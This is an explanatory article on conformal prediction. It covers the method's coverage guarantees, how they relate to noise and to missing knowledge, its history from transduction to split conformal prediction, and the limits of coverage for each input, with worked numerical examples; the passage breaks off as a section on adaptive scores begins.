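# Conformal prediction and the two kinds of uncertainty: what its coverage guarantee says about noise and about missing knowledge

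## Prediction sets, noise and missing knowledge

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses in advance, usually 90 per cent. The method treats the model as a black box, so it works with anything that makes predictions, from a straight line through a few points to a large neural network. The first versions date from the late 1990s. Most of the current interest comes from machine learning, where the models are too complicated for anyone to derive error bounds from their inner workings.

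Conformal prediction returns a prediction set, which is a list of labels when the answer is a label and usually an interval when the answer is a number. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) illustrates the first case with three photographs of a fox squirrel, each harder to classify than the last. A neural network estimates a probability for every label on its list. The method uses a few hundred other photographs with known labels, the calibration data, to set a threshold, and keeps every label whose probability clears it. An easy photograph may get one label and a hard one half a dozen.

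### What 90% coverage means

Let X be the input, Y its true answer, C(X) the prediction set and α the error rate that the user tolerates. The guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, which statisticians call marginal coverage. With n calibration points and no ties among their scores, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so with 500 calibration photographs and α = 0.1 it is between 90% and 90.2%. Both bounds hold for any model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a poor model produces large, possibly infinite, sets, but that these sets still contain the truth as often as the user asked.

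"Marginal" here means averaged over both the new input and the calibration data. Suppose nine in ten inputs are easy and their prediction sets contain the truth 95% of the time, while the sets for the remaining tenth contain it only 45% of the time. Average coverage is exactly 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds, although the set for a hard input is more likely to miss the truth than contain it. Conditional coverage is a stronger property, which requires the set to contain the truth with probability at least 1 − α at each input separately. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is for her and has much less use for the test's average reliability.

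The method's one assumption about the data is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data points is equally probable, so shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pile, although they are not independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give another example with two binary variables, where the outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8 and the outcomes (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, even though the variables are dependent and differ three times in four. In conformal prediction, exchangeability makes the new point's score equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. The assumption fails when conditions change between calibration and use, for instance when the photographs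 start to come from a different camera.

### Two coins

Users tend to read a large prediction set as a sign of doubt, which can have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true relation between input and answer, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

Someone tosses a coin a thousand times and gets heads on half of the tosses, so she knows it is fair, or very nearly so. She also has a second coin, which nobody has tossed and which may be bent. Her probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins, since she has no reason to favour either side of the second. A label distribution is the list of probabilities of the possible labels for a given input, so both coins have the same one, (0.5, 0.5).

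Only the second coin's bias is still largely unknown to her. Suppose she started by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally probable for each coin, and that she updates by Bayes' rule. If each coin now lands heads ten times in a row, her probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.505 for the first coin and to 0.917 for the second. Her two original forecasts were identical, so they could not show which one would change more.

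The distinction between noise and missing knowledge is an old one in statistics. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite Ronald Fisher's remark that not knowing the chances of some events, and knowing those chances to be equal, are "two quite different states of knowledge". Their own example is whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can look it up in a dictionary (it means head).

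The difference between the two coins matters if she can refuse the bet, postpone it, or pay for a trial toss, which is worth money with the second coin and close to nothing with the first. It doesn't matter if she must bet on a single toss now, as Bayesian statisticians often say. But it does matter over a long run of tosses. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, reports an argument by the philosopher Henry Kyburg. If heads has probability 1/2 and the tosses are independent, then a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads with probability above 0.999. This is sound for the fair coin, but it is bizarre to be so sure of it for a coin that nobody has tossed.

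Bayesians have a good reply to Kyburg. To someone who doesn't know the second coin's bias, its tosses are exchangeable but not independent, because each head makes the next head more probable. If she starts by treating all biases as equally probable, every number of heads from zero to a million is equally probable, and the chance of landing in Kyburg's range is about 0.4%. So probability theory can express the difference between the coins, provided that she keeps the joint distribution over many tosses or the distribution over biases. The difference disappears if she keeps only the distribution for one toss, which is the only kind of distribution an ordinary classifier outputs.

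### One distribution and a set of distributions

The difference between the two coins disappears because a Bayesian's probability of heads is the bias α averaged over her beliefs about α. A flat distribution from 0 to 1 gives 1/2, and so does a spike at α = 1/2. The entropy of the predicted outcome, the standard measure of how spread out its distribution is, is also the same for both coins, at one bit.

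Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that probability distributions represent ignorance poorly because probabilities must add up to one. Someone who describes her knowledge as a set of possible outcomes can express less knowledge by adding an outcome, without changing the others. With a distribution, she can raise the probability of one outcome only by lowering that of another, so there is no obvious way to express less knowledge. The uniform distribution, traditionally used to represent ignorance, also depends on how she describes the problem. If a cube's sides are between 1 and 2 metres long, a uniform distribution over the length gives probability 0.5 to a side under 1.5 metres. A uniform distribution over the volume, which lies between 1 and 8 cubic metres, gives the same event probability 0.34.

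One remedy is to use many distributions at once. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all of which count as possible. Convex means that the set also contains every weighted average of its members. The name comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* likens such a set to a committee in which each distribution is the opinion of one member. For a coin, a distribution is given by one number, the probability of heads, so a credal set is an interval between 0 and 1. If the coin is known to be fair, the interval shrinks to the single point 0.5. If the evidence for fairness is a thousand tosses, the interval runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.53, and if nobody has tossed the coin, it runs from 0 to 1.

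The lowest and highest probabilities that distributions in the set give to an event are its lower and upper probability, and Halpern takes the gap between them as a description of ignorance about that event. For heads, the gap is 0 with the first coin and 1 with the second. In his other example, a bag holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Red has lower and upper probability 0.3, so there is uncertainty about drawing red but no ignorance. Blue has lower probability 0 and upper probability 0.7. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "blue or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse.

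### Predictors and data of first and second order

In machine learning, these two ways of answering correspond to first-order and second-order predictors. A first-order predictor outputs one label distribution per input, so it would output (0.5, 0.5) for both coins. An image classifier that lists a probability for each label is a first-order predictor. A second-order predictor outputs either a credal set or a distribution over label distributions, such as the spike and the flat curve above. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for uncertainty methods, defines both types. A common way to build a second-order predictor is to train several networks on the same task and output the set of their label distributions and all mixtures of them.

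A credal set can support conclusions that a single distribution cannot. In an example from *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025), the credal set puts the probability of label A between 0.6 and 0.7, that of B between 0.3 and 0.4, and that of C between 0 and 0.1. If the credal set contains the true label distribution, the prediction set {A, B} contains the true label with probability at least 0.9 at this input. A classifier that outputs (0.65, 0.3, 0.05) gives {A, B} a probability of 0.95, with no indication of how far off that figure may be. However, Javanmardi and colleagues note that second-order predictors come without any formal notion of reliability. Conformal prediction has one, but it applies to sets of labels rather than sets of distributions.

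Checking a credal set requires knowing the true label distribution, which ordinary datasets don't provide because each photograph comes with only one label. In first-order data, each input comes with a label distribution, which in practice means the votes of many annotators. If seven out of ten people label a photograph "squirrel" and three label it "marmot", the distribution is (0.7, 0.3), and the coverage of a prediction set at that photograph is the sum of the probabilities of the labels in the set. Hofman and colleagues consider vote shares a reasonable proxy for the true distribution, and they treat the annotators' own confusion as part of the random process. But an annotator who cannot tell a marmot from a squirrel lacks knowledge, so this choice counts some missing knowledge as noise.

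### A disputed division

The line between noise and missing knowledge depends on which features the model is given. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count the randomness of the outcome given the input as aleatoric uncertainty. They count as epistemic both the gap between the best possible predictor and the best one in the chosen class of models, and the gap between that one and the model that training produced. When two outcome classes overlap on a single measured feature, a second feature may separate them completely, in which case the apparent noise came from a missing measurement. The second feature also makes the model harder to fit, so epistemic uncertainty goes up as aleatoric uncertainty goes down.

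Even the uncertainty about a fair coin toss is partly missing knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that somebody who knew the full physical state of a coin in flight could predict its landing better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about physical models, where a richer model can capture structure that a simpler one treats as irreducible noise.

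Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a different argument against the division, using a simple proof. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, a hidden bit, itself a fair coin flip, fixes the label. The uncertainty about a label in the second region is one full bit, and all of it is epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. No amount of data from the first region reduces this uncertainty, but one label from the second region removes it. In a noisy version, where the label agrees with the hidden bit 90% of the time, the epistemic part stays at 0.37 nats (one bit is 0.69 nats) however much data arrives from the first region, while ten labels from the second region bring it below 0.007 nats. Young concludes that "reducible" is meaningless unless we specify which data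 would do the reducing, and splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove.

Others doubt that anyone can measure the two kinds separately. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and mixed pictures of house numbers into the test data. They used disagreement among the networks to measure epistemic uncertainty, as is common. Disagreement rose together with the measure of noise, and it was not systematically higher for the house numbers, which the networks had no way of classifying correctly. They argue for a third category, domain uncertainty, for whether an input belongs to the problem. Their experiment is evidence about ensembles, though, and the two kinds could be distinct even if ensembles measure them badly. *Rethinking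 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers use the two words for more concepts than two words can cover. Still, once someone fixes the features, the class of models and the source of further data, the distinction between the two kinds is definite enough to test a method against.

Conformal prediction is an obvious method to test. Angelopoulos and Bates write that the sets grow when the model is uncertain "or the image is intrinsically hard", which covers both missing knowledge and noise. The two cases call for different actions from a user who is given a set of six labels. If the photograph is truly ambiguous, more training photographs will not shorten the list. If the network has had too few squirrels to learn from, more photographs will shorten it, and meanwhile a zoologist could identify the animal. There are reasons to expect the size of the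 set to reflect either kind of uncertainty. The method usually runs on top of a first-order predictor, whose output can be the same for both kinds. But the threshold comes from the scores of the true labels in the calibration data, and some of those scores are bad because the model is bad. So does the size of a conformal set reflect noise in the outcome or gaps in what the model has learned?

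## 1998–2008: prediction sets built from hypothesis tests

Conformal prediction builds its prediction sets from hypothesis tests. To predict the label of a new photograph, the user adds it to the data under one candidate label, say "cat", and tests whether the enlarged dataset still looks exchangeable. If the photograph labeled "cat" is among the strangest examples in the dataset, the test rejects "cat". The user does the same for every other label, and the prediction set consists of the labels the tests did not reject. Its size therefore depends on how strange the wrong labels look and on how the user measures strangeness.

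### From lottery tickets to ranks

The idea came from Royal Holloway, University of London. A learning algorithm normally extracts a general rule from known examples and applies it to new ones. In a 1996 lecture, which appeared online as *Machine Learning* (2025), Alexander Gammerman suggested predicting a new example directly from the old ones, which he called transduction. He hoped this would save computing time and attach a degree of confidence to predictions that were otherwise "black and white".

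Two years later, Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an algorithm for two classes in *Learning by Transduction* (1998). It uses Vapnik's support vector machine, which separates two groups of points with a band. The band's position depends only on the points at its edges, inside it or on the wrong side of it, which are called support vectors. The algorithm fits the machine twice, once with the new point in each group. Suppose 5% of all points are support vectors in one of these fits. If the points are exchangeable, the new one had a 5% chance of being among them. Gammerman and colleagues turn this into a fair lottery, in which a £1 ticket pays £20 if the new point is a support vector and nothing otherwise. If the ticket wins, either the label is wrong or an event with a 5% chance has happened. Statisticians now call such a payout an e-value, and Angelopoulos and Bates note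 that the method began with e-values and moved to p-values by 1999.

A support vector machine gives every point a weight, which is zero for points that fit well and large for outliers. *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) introduced p-values based on the rank of the new point's weight among all the weights, which distinguishes a mild misfit from a severe one. The p-value is the share of all weights, including the new point's, that are at least as large as the new point's. The method predicts the label with the larger p-value. In 20,000 trials at telling a handwritten 2 from a 7, with 200 training digits each time, it made 186 errors, against 191 for an ordinary support vector machine. With only 20 training digits it did worse, making 640 errors against 522.

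Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the general theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" while they were writing it.

### Full conformal prediction

The ranking argument works with any model, given a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly an example fits the others. For numerical answers, the usual score is the distance between the true value and the model's prediction, |y − f(x)|. For labels, a common choice is one minus the probability the model gives the label.

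Full conformal prediction starts from n examples with known answers, a new input x and a tolerated error rate α. For each candidate answer y, the user takes these steps:

1. Add the pair (x, y) to the n examples.
2. Fit the model to all n + 1 examples, in a way that doesn't depend on their order, and compute their scores S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁. The last score belongs to (x, y).
3. Compute the p-value p(y) = (number of scores that are at least Sₙ₊₁) / (n + 1). The count includes Sₙ₊₁ itself, so the p-value is never zero.
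4. Keep y if p(y) > α.

*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) works through an example with no inputs. In 1900, students of Emanuel Czuber drew numbered balls from an urn and noted how often ball 1 came up in each hundred draws. Their first nineteen counts add up to 314 and range from 10 to 22, and the goal is to predict the twentieth with 95% coverage. A count's score is its distance from the average of all twenty, including the candidate for the twentieth. If the candidate is 24, the average is 16.9 and the candidate's score is 7.1. The next largest score is 6.9, for the count of 10, so 24 has a p-value of 1/20 and is excluded. If the candidate is 23, its score is 6.15 while the count of 10 scores 6.85, so 23 has a p-value of 2/20 and is kept. The prediction set is the whole numbers from 10 to 23, and the twentieth count was 16. Ronald Fisher's classical interval,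 which assumes that the numbers follow a normal distribution, contains the same whole numbers.

The method fits the model again for every candidate answer because a model usually fits its training examples better than new ones. If the user trained it on only the n old examples, the new example's score would tend to be too large compared with theirs, even for the true answer, and the set would leave out the true answer too often. Including the new pair in the training data means that all n + 1 examples are treated the same way. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage depends only on the fit that includes the true answer. The fits with wrong answers determine only how many wrong answers the set includes.

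Testing every candidate answer takes a lot of computation when the model is large. An image classifier with a thousand labels would need a thousand training runs for each new photograph. When the answer is a number, there are infinitely many candidates, but for some simple models, such as ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), a formula gives the prediction set without testing each one.

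### Split conformal prediction

Gammerman had hoped that transduction would reduce computation, but so far it had increased it. In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues went back to learning a general rule. They trained the model once, on one part of the data, and computed scores only on the rest, the calibration data. Neither the calibration examples nor the new example had influenced the model, so their scores were comparable without refitting. This is split conformal prediction, the version most people use today.

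The p-value has the same formula, with n now standing for the number of calibration examples. A single threshold gives the same prediction set without computing any p-values. Let k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. The two rules agree because p(y) exceeds α exactly when fewer than (1 − α)(n + 1) calibration scores lie below the candidate's score. This means at most k − 1 scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest is at least as large as the candidate's score.

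Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox, and there are nine calibration photographs. Each photograph's score is one minus the probability the network gave its true label. In increasing order, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For a new photograph, the network gives cat a probability of 0.65, dog 0.30 and fox 0.05.

| Label | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
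|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.35 | 4 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| dog | 0.70 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| fox | 0.95 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

At α = 0.2 the prediction set is {cat, dog}. The threshold gives the same set. Here k = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, and dog's score is just within it.

At α = 0.05, k is 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so by convention the threshold is infinite and every label stays in the set. With nine calibration scores, no p-value can be smaller than 1/10, so no test can reject a label at the 5% level. Excluding any label at 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration examples. The set here is {cat, dog, fox} because there are too few calibration photographs, whatever the new photograph looks like and however good the network is.

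Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the method on Boston house prices between $5,000 and $50,000, using 382 houses for training and 99 for calibration. At 90% coverage, the median interval was $9,500 wide, against $7,500 for a version that refitted the model. At 99% coverage, the method's median interval was narrower, at $15,600 against $18,800. Splitting the data therefore sacrificed little precision, and the method took only slightly more computation than ordinary prediction.

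With the plain distance as the score, every interval has the same width, because the method adds and subtracts the same threshold for each prediction. The width can't reflect that one house is harder to price than another, whether because of noise or missing knowledge. So Papadopoulos and colleagues also divided the distance by an estimate of the model's error for each house, obtained from a second regression. The intervals are then wider for houses with larger estimated errors.

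### Why the set contains the true answer

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new input together with its true answer. Sₙ₊₁ is unknown at the time of prediction, but the proof uses only its rank among the n + 1 scores. If the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, so are their scores, which means each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the new example's score. If no two scores are equal, Sₙ₊₁ is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, each with probability 1/(n + 1).

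The true answer is in the set if Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ has rank k or lower among all n + 1 scores, since at most k − 1 calibration scores then lie below it. There are k such ranks, so the probability of coverage is k/(n + 1). Because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up,

1 − α ≤ k/(n + 1) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

In the example with nine photographs, coverage at α = 0.2 is 80%. At α = 0.15, k is 9 and coverage is 90%, more than the 85% requested, because with nine scores coverage can change only in steps of ten percentage points.

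Ties can only raise coverage, because the p-value counts equal scores in the candidate's favour. The lower bound therefore still holds, but the upper bound can fail. If the score is the same for every example and every label, all p-values are 1 and the set always contains every label. Shafer and Vovk found a milder case when they computed 92% sets for 1,000 random samples of iris flowers. A score with few ties gave 91.8% coverage, and two with many ties gave about 96%. Ties may not explain every surplus. The house-price intervals contained the true price 94% to 98% of the time at a target of 90%, although the formula for 99 calibration examples without ties gives exactly 90%. Papadopoulos and colleagues don't explain the difference.

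Gammerman and Vovk (2008) explain in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* that breaking ties at random makes the error rate exactly α. They also report that the errors of full conformal prediction are independent of each other when the user learns each true label before predicting the next one. The share of errors therefore approaches α over a long run, even though the predictions all draw on the same growing dataset. On some 9,300 handwritten digits, at 97.5% coverage, they counted about 250 errors.

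The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so even a poor model keeps its coverage. Its sets are large because it gives bad scores to true answers in the calibration data, which raises the threshold and lets in many wrong answers. Gammerman and Vovk tested this on simulated data from a linear model with five coefficients, comparing conformal intervals with Bayesian ones, which rest on a prior assumption about the size of the coefficients. With the right assumption, the two kinds were equally narrow. Then they built both on the assumption that the coefficients were about 1% of their true size. The 90% Bayesian intervals stayed narrow but contained only about 15% of the true values, while the conformal intervals kept their coverage and became much wider. The noise was the same in both runs, so the extra width came entirely from the wrong model. This shows that conformal intervals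 respond to model error, at least on average over inputs.

The proof depends on how the user chooses the score. If a user computes prediction sets from several models and reports the smallest, the usual guarantee no longer holds for that set, because its model was chosen for having a low threshold. *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Kuchibhotla, 2021) calls this cherry-picking and restores the guarantee by computing a new threshold for the chosen model on data used neither to train the models nor to choose among them. The proof also requires exchangeability, which data that arrive in time order, such as weather records, usually violate. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) shows that the unmodified method loses only a little coverage when observations far apart in time are nearly independent.

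### Confidence, credibility and empty sets

A prediction set depends on α, and users may not want to commit to one value. Saunders and colleagues instead predict the label with the largest p-value and report two numbers with it. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, and credibility is the largest p-value. For the new photograph, the prediction is cat, with confidence 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and credibility 0.5. Confidence is the highest coverage level at which the set has only one label. The set is {cat} for α from 0.3 up to, but not including, 0.5, and empty for α of 0.5 or more.

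If the photograph shows one of the three animals, an empty set is an error and counts toward the share α that the user agreed to tolerate. It means that the photograph fits badly under every label. Gammerman and Vovk give the example of a classifier trained on digits that receives a letter. All ten digits may then have tiny p-values, so the confidence is close to 100% and only the low credibility indicates a problem. They show that if the data are exchangeable, credibility is at most 5% for no more than 5% of inputs, because it is never lower than the p-value of the true label. If low values are much more common than that, the new inputs probably differ from the old ones.

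Saunders and colleagues found that low credibility can also identify errors. They trained a support vector machine on 500 handwritten digits to tell 8 from the other digits, and it misclassified three of 100 test digits. Confidence in these three wrong answers was 95%, 96% and 99%, but their credibility was 4.6%, 4.5% and 0.8%. At most about five of the 100 digits should have had credibility that low, so a large part of that group were errors. Three digits are little evidence, but the result suggests that credibility provides information that confidence doesn't.

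Credibility reflects missing knowledge only in part, because it also depends on the score. Shafer and Vovk tried to tell two iris species apart by the length of one sepal, a leaf-like part of the flower. They had 24 flowers of known species and a new one whose sepal was longer than all of theirs. The prediction had a credibility of 32% with a score that compares the distances to the nearest flowers of each species, 8% with the distance from the species average, and 100% with a score based on a separating band. All three scores gave the right species, with confidence between 92% and 96%. The choice of score can therefore determine whether credibility warns that a flower is unlike the others.

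Noise can lower credibility too. Suppose the network in the cat and dog example gives a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, because the animal is half hidden and nobody could tell which it is. Both labels have a score of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.4, so credibility is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the first photograph. The network might give the same probabilities to an animal unlike any it has seen, and credibility would also be 0.4.

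### What a p-value is not

The 80% coverage of prediction sets at α = 0.2 describes the procedure over many uses, but it can be misread as the chance that a particular set contains the true label. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, find this mistake in applied papers that describe the sets as "individualized" measures of uncertainty. Shafer and Vovk explain the error with a bet. Before seeing any data, it is safe to offer odds of 4 to 1 that an 80% set will contain the true label. Nobody should keep to that offer once the set turns out to be empty or to contain every label, because it is then certain to be wrong or certain to be right.

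The p-values can similarly be misread as probabilities of the labels, but they need not add up to 100%. Gammerman and Vovk list them for a patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. Dyspepsia, the correct diagnosis, has a p-value of 80.56%, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) has 5.72%, and the other seven have less than 3% each. Together they add up to 93.6%. For the iris flower, the p-values of the two species add up to 12% with one score and 108% with another, although the flower certainly belongs to one of the two.

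The p-values don't add up to 100% because each is calculated from a different dataset, in which the photograph is entered with a different label. The p-value of cat is 0.5 because, when the photograph is entered as a cat, half of the ten scores are at least as large as its own. This measures how unusual the photograph would be if the animal were a cat. To find the probability that the animal is a cat, one would also have to know how common cats are among such photographs, and how often dogs and foxes produce the same network output. If the score is the same for everything, cat, dog and fox each have a p-value of 1, which can't be a probability because the animal would then be certain to be all three. Some later work treats p-values as upper limits on probabilities, which need not add up to 100%, and derives a credal set from them.

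## 2008–2021: coverage on average and coverage for each input

A 90% coverage guarantee averages over the input, its true label and the calibration data. A user normally has one calibration set and one input, so coverage in her case may not be 90%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when each of the three is fixed.

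He tried split conformal prediction on 4,601 messages, a mix of spam and ordinary email. He trained a model on 2,602 of them, calibrated on 999 and tested on 1,000, with a target error rate of 5%, and repeated this with eight random splits. The prediction sets missed the true label for 5.75% of messages on average, but for 9.1% of spam and only 3.6% of ordinary email. The error rate also varied with the input, from 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs to 2.9% for messages with many.

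The difference in error rates between labels is easy to remove. To test the label "spam", the user compares the message's score only with the scores of calibration messages that are spam, and tests "email" the same way. In Vovk's experiment, this brought the error rate to about 5% for each label. Each label needs its own calibration examples, and Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100.

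### Coverage with one calibration set

Suppose the user keeps one calibration set and new photographs keep arriving. Her coverage is the share of new scores at or below her threshold, the k-th smallest of her n calibration scores. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, only the ranks of the scores matter, so if there are no ties we can treat the scores as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.88 then means a coverage of 88%. Across calibration sets, coverage therefore has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

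With 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1, k is 901 and the distribution is Beta(901, 100). Its mean is 0.900 and its standard deviation is 0.0095, so about 19 users in 20 get coverage between 88.1% and 91.8%. With the nine photographs of the cat, dog and fox example and α = 0.2, the distribution is Beta(8, 2). Its mean is 80%, as the guarantee requires, but about one user in five gets coverage below 70%.

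Vovk also gives a simple bound that needs no Beta tables. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the error rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For 1,000 calibration points, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 13.9%, while the exact distribution gives 11.6%. Using the exact distribution, a user who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can run the method with α of about 0.085.

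Coverage measured in an experiment varies more than this, because a finite test set adds its own noise. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) treats this noise as negligible only from about a million test points. Vovk's eight error rates ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%, and the calibration data and the 1,000 test messages each account for a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Full conformal prediction has no such general law. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) cites bounds for it that require a stable training algorithm, roughly one whose predictions change little when one example changes.

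Uncertainty about the coverage a particular calibration set gives is epistemic, since more calibration data would remove it. But the prediction sets hardly show it, because a set of two labels looks the same whether the threshold came from nine calibration photographs or a thousand.

### Why coverage for each input is out of reach

Coverage for each input is much harder to guarantee than coverage on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions have 95% coverage on average but are wrong for every patient under 25.

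Coverage can vary across inputs even when the input carries no information about the output. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which X and Y are independent and standard normal. The smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the points (X, Y) is a disc with a radius of 2.15. The slice of the disc at a given x is a prediction set for Y, and these sets have 90% marginal coverage. At x = 0 the set runs from −2.15 to 2.15 and contains Y 97% of the time. At x = 2 it runs from −0.78 to 0.78 and contains Y 56% of the time, and beyond 2.15 it is empty. The noise is the same at every x, so the best 90% interval is always −1.64 to 1.64. The sets are smallest where data are scarcest, so it would be wrong to read a small set here as a sign of knowledge.

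Lei and Wasserman proved that no method can fix this in general, and Vovk gave a version that also applies to labels. If a method has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every possible distribution of the data, then it returns an interval of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly, as is the case with continuous measurements. If the answer is a label, each label is in the set at such inputs with probability at least 1 − α, so with ten labels and α = 0.1, the set contains at least nine labels on average.

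The proof compares two distributions whose datasets almost always look the same. Suppose that under a distribution P, for inputs in a region E, the method returns intervals no longer than C more than a share α of the time. We can make E as small as we like. If E has a probability of one in a million, a dataset of 1,000 points contains nothing from E 99.9% of the time. Let Q be the same as P outside E, but with the answers inside E spread evenly over a range vastly longer than C. A dataset from Q almost always looks like one from P, so the method still returns short intervals in E more than a share α of the time. Nearly all of these intervals miss under Q, so the method's error rate in E is above α, even though its guarantee was supposed to cover Q as well.

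Vovk notes that the bound can't be improved. A method that ignores the data and returns the set of all possible answers with probability 1 − α, and the empty set otherwise, has exact conditional coverage but is useless.

The argument works because the user has no data from E and has assumed nothing that connects E to the places where she does have data. If she assumes that similar inputs have similar distributions of answers, she rules out Q, and Lei and Wasserman construct a method whose conditional coverage then approaches the target as the data grow. If the same input recurs, she can calibrate on the examples that share it. Coverage at each input therefore requires some knowledge about that input, from either data or assumptions.

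### Groups and shifts

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet the weaker requirement of 1 − α coverage within every group of inputs that has a probability of at least δ. A crude way to meet it is to require marginal coverage of 1 − αδ, which is 99.5% when α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Even if all the errors fall in one group that makes up a tenth of the patients, that group's error rate is only 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that when inputs are continuous, no method gives essentially shorter intervals on average than this crude one. If the noise is normal and the model is right, the 99.5% interval is about 43% longer than an ordinary 95% interval.

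The requirement is so demanding because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of, made up of scattered inputs that happen to be absent from the data. Coverage becomes easier to achieve when the user restricts the groups, for example to balls of patients similar to a given patient. The difficulty depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the collection of groups, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For balls in d dimensions it is d + 1. Barber and colleagues show that no method improves on the crude solution if this dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of data points, and that a modified split conformal method is close to the best of its kind if the dimension is much smaller than δn/log²n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. If these vary continuously, no method that guarantees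 coverage on every ball of photographs can improve on the crude solution with fewer than about 75,000 examples.

If the user names a few separate groups in advance, such as men and women, she can calibrate on each group separately and have exact coverage in each. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, put this and the harder cases on one scale. They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to

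E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true answer and 0 if not. Requiring this only for constant functions gives marginal coverage. Requiring it for functions that are 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage in each group, and the groups may now overlap. A non-negative f can also stand for a change in the mix of inputs, with f(x) large for inputs that become more common. Conditional coverage is therefore the same thing as coverage under every possible change in the mix.

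Their method replaces the single threshold with a function of the input. For coverage within groups, it gives each group a number, and the threshold at x is the sum of the numbers for the groups that contain x. The method includes the new input's unknown score when it fits these numbers, much as full conformal prediction does. Coverage in a group G is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + |𝒢|/((n + 1)P(X ∈ G)), where |𝒢| is the number of groups. With α = 0.1, 10,000 calibration points, and ten groups that each contain a tenth of the inputs, coverage in each group is between 90% and 91%.

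*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that users rarely know which class of functions to choose, and that the prediction sets may be too large to be useful. However, it is hard to raise coverage for under-covered groups without making the sets larger.

### Scores that adapt the size of the set

Other researchers kept the marginal guarantee and looked for scores that come close to conditional coverage in practice. For numerical answers, the oldest such score is the one behind the 2002 house-price intervals, which divides the error by an estimate σ(x) of how large errors usually are near the input:

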